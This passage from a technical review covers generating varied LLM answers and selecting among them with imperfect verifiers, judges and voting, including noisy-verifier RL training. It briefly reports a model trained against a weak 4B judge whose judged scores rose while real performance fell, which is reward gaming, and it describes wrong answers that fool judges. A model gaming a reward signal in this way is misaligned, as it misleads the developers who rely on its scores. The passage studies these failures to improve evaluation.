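In tests with GPT-5-mini, Hu and colleagues removed the search from DIVERGE in one version and the revision in another. Quality fell noticeably both times. These tests don't show how much the ranking formula contributed, because both versions differed from the full system in other ways. A builder could measure its contribution by ranking by relevance alone and changing nothing else.

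Plan-and-Refine gives clearer evidence about planning and revising, although it produces one broad answer instead of several different ones. A model writes a plan that lists aspects of the question, with a search query for each. It then writes an answer from the plan and the retrieved documents. The full system does this with several plans, edits each answer repeatedly, and uses a trained scoring model to choose the best answer.

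| Method, using Gemma 2 | Coverage of subtopics | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| One plan, no training or editing | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| One plan from a trained planner, no editing | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Full system | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Planning alone covered more subtopics but made the answers less factual. Salemi and colleagues found that using more plans mainly improved coverage, while more rounds of editing mainly improved factuality. They had trained the system to score well on the same automatic measure used to evaluate it, so human judgments are a useful check. Two annotators compared its answers to 50 questions with those of a trained RAG system. They preferred its coverage 64% of the time and the RAG system's 26% of the time.

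### Costs and weak answers

DIVERGE needs at least 38 model calls to produce ten answers, two for the first and four for each of the other nine. Repeated sampling needs ten calls, and asking for all ten in a list needs one. Hu and colleagues found that web search took most of the time, as it did for ordinary RAG. DIVERGE's extra steps used more tokens, and its shorter final answers offset only part of the increase.

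The experiments ran every method one request at a time, which hides another difference in speed. Repeated samples can run in parallel, but each round of DIVERGE depends on which viewpoints and passages earlier rounds used, so its rounds must run in order. In a live system, a user could wait much longer for ten answers from DIVERGE than for ten repeated samples.

Hu and colleagues also examined 30 of DIVERGE's low-quality answers:

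- 40% had drifted away from what the user wanted. One user asked how to switch scenes in the animation program Blender without a video editor, and the answer recommended Blender's own video editor.
- 30% were too general. A request for websites selling alternative clothes led to suggestions to browse Reddit and Instagram.
- 17% were too narrow. An answer about security concerns when travelling to Italy concentrated on heatwaves.

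These faults mostly come from choosing a poor viewpoint. False claims are missing from the list, but the audit started from answers with low quality scores, so it would have missed false claims that the judge accepted.

Some questions may also have too few good viewpoints. The system wrote ten answers per question, but when two people inspected the viewpoints for 50 questions, they established only that each had at least four distinct and meaningful ones. A builder could let the model stop when it has nothing useful to add, instead of fixing the number of answers in advance.

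### When variety is wanted

An open question can have many good answers, but each one must meet the question's constraints. For example, if the question asks how to switch scenes in Blender without a video editor, none of the answers should use one.

When a question has one correct answer, variety only adds wrong ones, so Hu and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to stop after one answer to such questions. The model correctly decided whether to stop 99% of the time on a mixture of open questions and short factual ones. Those two kinds are fairly easy to tell apart, so the rate may be lower on questions that combine them, such as which mountain is cheapest to climb in July.

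Some questions have one correct answer that nobody knows yet. For example, Infinity-Chat includes a request to explain why a web server fails to load an image when a certain filter is on. There may be only one cause, but several guesses are useful because the user can test each one. They would be harmful if the system presented them all as facts.

Hu and colleagues warn that in health, finance, law and safety, a search for new viewpoints can bring in unreliable or fringe ones. For example, another treatment for an illness is useful only if it works. In these fields, a builder should require good evidence for a viewpoint before the model writes an answer from it, even if that leaves only two or three answers.

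## Selecting among varied answers with an imperfect check

Variety raises the chance that a set of answers includes a good one, but someone who needs a single answer benefits only if a check can find it. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 independent answers have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one correct answer. The chance drops to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) if the 20 answers are so alike that they amount to only four separate attempts.

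*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough formula for the effective number of attempts:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between their successes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Twenty answers are equivalent to four independent ones when ρ is only about 0.21.

Answers to the same problem are often far from independent. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama 3 8B solved MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Based on the measured success rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model may not help much. Gemma 7B, from a different company, tended to fail on the same problems, and the two models' success rates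 had a correlation of 0.80.

### Why more sampling can mean more false passes

Suppose a check passes 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of the answers are correct, 68% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, the figure falls to 16%, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones 99 to 1 and 5% of them still pass.

Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer when software samples N answers and returns a random one of those that pass:

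P(correct) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that an answer is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes, correct or not. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a / s, the share of passing answers that are correct, doesn't change. The table applies the formula to the two cases above. The rest of the time, no answer passes and the software returns nothing.

| Answers sampled | 10% are correct: returns a correct one | 10% are correct: returns a wrong one | 1% are correct: returns a correct one | 1% are correct: returns a wrong one |
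|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 36% | 17% | 4% | 22% |
| 20 | 65% | 31% | 11% | 59% |
| 100 | 68% | 32% | 16% | 84% |

On the harder question, going from 5 samples to 100 adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer and 62 to the chance of a wrong one. In a set split evenly between easier and harder questions, the share of returned answers that are wrong rises from 47% with one sample per question to 58% with 100. The easier questions usually get a passing answer early, so more of the later passing answers come from the harder ones.

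If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, a passing answer is worth returning only when the share of passing answers that are correct exceeds c / (1 + c). With c = 1 this threshold is 50%, so sampling is always worthwhile on the easier question and never on the harder one. For an even mixture of the two, the best number of samples is three.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real code. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used the original tests as the check. They then used a larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With a large enough penalty,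 it was best to make no attempts. These models are old, and the share of false passes rose much more slowly for some than for others, so five isn't a reliable limit for other systems.

Answers that took many attempts to find deserve more suspicion. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people re-examine maths solutions that an automatic check had passed. They found that 28% of the solutions were wrong for problems that needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Some of these solutions may have reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning, which matters less to a user who wants only the answer. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, found only 7%, 10% and 13% wrong in the same groups, so a builder who uses another model to estimate false passes could badly underestimate them.

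### When extra checks repeat the same mistake

Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language model judges, so a majority vote would pass all of those.

A majority vote over several judge calls can lower the share of passing answers that are correct. Suppose a judge passes any correct answer 95% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 30% are deceptive and pass 70% of the time, while the rest never pass. One call therefore passes 95% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. A majority vote over three calls passes 99% of correct answers and 24% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, the share of passing answers that are correct falls from 82% to 81%. This share falls whenever voting raises the pass rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the pass rate for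 correct ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Adding tests may not improve selection much if the tests share the same flaw. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests to select among 64 programs, but the tests rested on a false premise. Raising the number of tests from 5 to as many as 30 changed the rate of avoidable wrong selections by at most 0.4 points on one benchmark and about 3 on another.

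A better check can help far more. In the earlier example, cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of passing answers that are correct from 68% to 91% on the easier question and from 16% to 49% on the harder one. *T1* (2025) takes this approach, using tools to filter out wrong answers before a model ranks the rest.

A builder can use a small labelled trial to choose the number of answers, models and judge calls. Iyengar's method for this typically uses 8 to 64 answers per task. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

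### Selecting by vote or with a judge

The simplest way to select is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no judge. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found that correct answers to many of them were present but rare. On MATH, voting among Llama 3 8B's answers stayed near 43% accuracy, while the chance that at least one answer was correct reached 98%.

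A learned check can recover some of these answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the 32 answers included at least one right and one wrong, voting selected a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, and the learned check did so 3.1% of the time. Ordinary code could check a Countdown answer exactly by doing the arithmetic, so the result mainly shows how often voting can miss a right answer.

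Xu and colleagues tested TIR-Judge, which they trained to run code, on the same kind of selection. It chose among several answers to each problem, including 16 per problem for AIME, a mathematics competition. The table shows the 8B version trained without a teacher, comparing answers in pairs. RRM-7B is a text-only judge that also compares pairs. AIME combines the 2024 and 2025 problems, BigCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether responses follow exact instructions.

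| Problems and answering model | One answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (60), Gemma 3 27B | 11 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
| AIME (60), Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| AIME (60), Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 46 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| AIME (60), R1-Distill 8B | 44 | 46 | 47 | 47 |
| BigCodeBench (1,139), DeepSeek-Coder | 285 | 328 | 379 | 448 |
| BigCodeBench (1,139), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 358 | 401 | 434 | 473 |
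| IFEval (541), Qwen2.5-32B | 425 | 436 | 436 | 465 |
| IFEval (541), Qwen2.5-72B | 446 | 457 | 454 | 476 |

TIR-Judge helped most when the answering model was often wrong but sometimes right. With Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, it selected 27 correct answers, while voting selected 8. With the strongest answering model, voting did slightly better than either judge. A smaller TIR-Judge that was given several answers at once did even worse, selecting 46 correct answers, the same number as taking a single answer without selection.

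Voting works much better on AIME, where every answer is a whole number, than on tasks like writing programs or letters, where two answers rarely match exactly. The AIME rows are therefore the fairest comparison with voting. On IFEval, RRM-7B did no better than voting, while TIR-Judge gained 19 to 29 problems, probably because code can count words and letters. But the two judges also differ in their base model and training data, so the tool may not explain the whole gap.

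The pairs formed a knockout tournament, which limits the number of comparisons but can easily eliminate a rare correct answer. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it has to win four comparisons in a row. A judge that is right in 90% of comparisons would select it only 66% of the time.

Checking each part of a question separately seems to help when the question requires web research. *FineVerify* (2026) checks the evidence for each sub-question, and its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one answer to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. When a model was instead given all the answers to combine, accuracy stopped improving after 12 answers.

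### Checking the documents before answering

A system can also check whether its documents are good enough before it writes anything. Diversify-Verify-Adapt, or DIVA, does this for ambiguous questions such as "Who played the Weasley brothers in Harry Potter?", which could be about any of several brothers. In, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Diversify-verify-adapt*, describe these steps:

1. A language model identifies what is ambiguous and writes a separate question for each reading.
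2. Software selects passages for each reading, then keeps those with the highest average similarity to all the readings.
3. A model decides, for each reading, whether the passages contain enough to answer it.
4. If they cover at least one reading, the model answers from them. If they cover none, it answers from memory.

In and colleagues had found that, for only 34.6% of questions in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, a single search returned passages covering every interpretation of the question. For 15.7%, the passages covered none of the interpretations, and the model answered better from memory than from the passages, which is the reason for the fourth step.

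With GPT-4, ordinary RAG scored 39.6 for giving the different correct answers. Searching for each reading of the question raised this to 41.0, and adding the check raised it to 42.0. An older method that searches repeatedly scored 41.8 but took 53 seconds per question instead of 27. The gains are small, partly because the searches still often missed required answers. The top five passages contained the required answers for 37.0% of questions, up from 35.2%, and for 41.5% when the system used the dataset's own list of readings.

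The check tests only whether the documents are sufficient, so the model can still give a wrong answer from sufficient documents. Answers the model gives from memory are not checked. In and colleagues also found that results depended more on which model did the checking than on which model proposed the readings.

The averaging in the second step could remove useful variety. Suppose a passage has a similarity of 0.9 to one of three readings and 0.2 to the other two, for an average of 0.43. A vague passage with a similarity of 0.5 to all three would rank higher, even though the first passage might be the only one that answers the reading it closely matches.

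### Why training can tolerate more random errors

Developers also use checks to train models, and some kinds of checking error do much less damage in training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with some deliberately wrong test results. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and in the main experiment, software sometimes reversed every test result for all 16 at once. The model's score is roughly the share of correct tests its programs passed on 90 other problems, averaged over two late points in training.

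| Groups with reversed results | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 88.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 88.4 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 80.6 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 53.5 |

The results are uncertain because each row comes from only four to six training runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training can tolerate these errors because it averages over many groups. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction from a correct one, so if 20 groups in 100 are reversed, they cancel 20 of the 80 correct ones and leave a net push from 60 in the right direction. When selecting an answer for a user, a reversed verdict can give that user a wrong answer, and a correct verdict on the next question doesn't fix it.

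The kind of error matters as much as the rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for whole groups of programs 10% of the time, the best score fell from 90.0 to 89.1. At the same rate, it fell to 86.4 when they reversed all the results for individual programs, and to 85.4 when they reversed individual test results. These errors can change which program in a group looks best. The study had only two training runs for each kind of error.

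All these errors were random and redrawn each time a problem came up. A check that always accepts the same wrong answer pushes the model in the same direction every time, so its errors don't cancel. Plesner and colleagues didn't simulate such errors, but they did replace the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30B judge and 70.4 with a 4B judge. The scores the 4B judge gave kept rising while the model's real performance fell. Each judge was used in only one run, but the paper's title is too optimistic for a check like the 4B judge.

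Sampling more answers to find ones that pass the check can also make training data worse. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of passing and failing maths solutions. Sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of two gave three times as many pairs but lowered the trained model's average score from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute this partly to lucky guesses that passed the check.

### When a check removes correct but unusual answers

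A check can reject a correct answer for being unusual. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a maths check that compares text and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference answer is written as (6 − e²)/(6e²), which is the same number. A search check that rejects answers for lack of evidence has a similar weakness, because fewer pages discuss a little-known answer than a popular one.

Suppose a model gives 100 recommendations, of which 70 are good. Forty of the good ones are the same familiar suggestion, and the other 30 are unusual and all different. The check passes 38 of the 40 familiar ones, 6 of the 30 unusual ones, and 3 of the 30 bad ones. It rejects 80% of the good unusual suggestions and only 5% of the familiar ones, yet it looks excellent because about 94% of the recommendations that pass are good.

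Measuring diversity before and after the check can reveal this, but the comparison needs some care. Bad answers are often varied too, so total diversity should fall when a check removes them. The builder should therefore have people label a sample and compare only the good answers. Removing any answers at all also tends to lower diversity, so the builder should compare those that passed with an equally large random selection:

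| | All 70 good answers | 44 chosen at random | 44 that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 31 | About 20 | 7 |
| Hill–Shannon diversity | 8.5 | About 7.1 | 1.9 |

Both sets are the same size, so the drop from 7.1 to 1.9 comes from which answers the check rejects. Majority voting would be even worse here because it would keep only the familiar suggestion.

Some variety may be lost before the check runs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) compared eight answers from a 7B model to each of 100 maths problems. With sampling settings that favour likely words, 58.3% of the answers were duplicates. After training with GRPO, the same general method that Plesner and colleagues used, 83.3% were. So a builder who wants varied advice should measure diversity after training as well as after filtering.

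The builder can avoid losing good unusual answers by sending any answer without enough evidence to a second search or a person instead of rejecting it. If a system such as DIVERGE has assigned each answer a viewpoint, software can also check each viewpoint's answers separately and keep the best one from each if it passes. Such procedures can be compared by the number of correct answers among the first K, counting equivalent answers once, a score used in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Repeating a correct answer doesn't raise this score, and neither does adding different wrong ones.
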